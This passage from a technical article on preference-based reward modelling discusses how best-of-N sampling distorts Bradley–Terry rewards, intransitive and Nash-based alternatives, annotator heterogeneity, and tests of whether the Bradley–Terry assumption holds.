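where $F(y)$ is the share of generated answers that are no better than $y$.

This reward ranks answers correctly, but its gaps don't measure how much better one answer is than another. An answer at the 90th percentile gets 0.59 more reward than the median answer when $N=2$ and 4.1 more when $N=8$, although the true difference in quality is the same. The noise that makes the model fit comes from sampling, not human inconsistency, because the separately drawn answer is sometimes better than the one labelled as chosen.

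In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same $N$ candidates as the chosen one. This makes the data separable, as described earlier, so the preferences don't have an exact Bradley–Terry form. For a convex class of bounded rewards, the fit still approaches the one for independently drawn rejected answers as $N$ grows. The average squared difference between the two fits' reward gaps shrinks like $1/(N-1)$ if the rejected answer is picked at random, and exponentially if it is the worst candidate.

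A larger $N$ increases the margins but reduces connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when preference labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are easy to obtain and generating answers is the bottleneck. They also suggest generating more answers of intermediate quality between those that are most important to distinguish, because this widens the gap between those answers.

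### Richer models of choice

Another option is to model the cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log-odds into a difference of scores and a cyclic part. For the three-answer cycle, all scores are zero and the cyclic part is $\ln2$ per pair. If both parts are linear in their parameters, the negative log-likelihood is still convex. The drawback is that there are more parameters to estimate. For 100 answers, the Bradley–Terry model has 99 free reward gaps, while an unrestricted model has 4,950 log-odds and so needs a strong prior or informative features.

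The cyclic part improves predictions but gives a policy no single number to maximise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. For the groups of 55%, 40% and 5%, it always gives A, which the Bradley–Terry fit ranks second.

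Some methods instead fit a separate reward to each type of annotator, but anonymous pairwise comparisons can't identify the types. For example, one population might be split evenly between people who rank three answers A, B, C and people who rank them C, B, A, while in another all six rankings are equally common. Both populations split 50:50 on every pair. Asking people to rank all three answers would distinguish the populations, because everyone in the first ranks B second. The batch-cutting method described earlier doesn't help, since it tolerates some wrong answers but still assumes a single true reward.

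### Testing the assumption

Whether any of these replies is needed depends on how badly the model fits. For three answers, we can test the fit by comparing the likelihood of the best Bradley–Terry model with the likelihood under three unrestricted choice probabilities. By the usual large-sample formula, about 23 independent comparisons of each pair give an 80% chance of detecting the two-thirds cycle at the 5% level. For larger sets of items, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) analyses how well a test can distinguish data that follow the model from data that don't.

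Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing whether the chosen and rejected answers are independent, though they expect this to be difficult with high-dimensional data. This test can also reject data that fit the model perfectly, as in the example where people compare A only with B and C only with D. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from data to future work.

Many language-model data sets contain only two answers per prompt, so they can't be used to check whether choices among three answers are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. With only two answers, a model that gives each answer its own reward can fit any choice probability between 0 and 1 exactly. If a model that computes rewards from shared features fits poorly, this could mean either that the features are inadequate or that people don't choose as the model assumes. Collecting a third answer to some prompts, and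 asking several people to compare all three pairs, would help to separate the two explanations.
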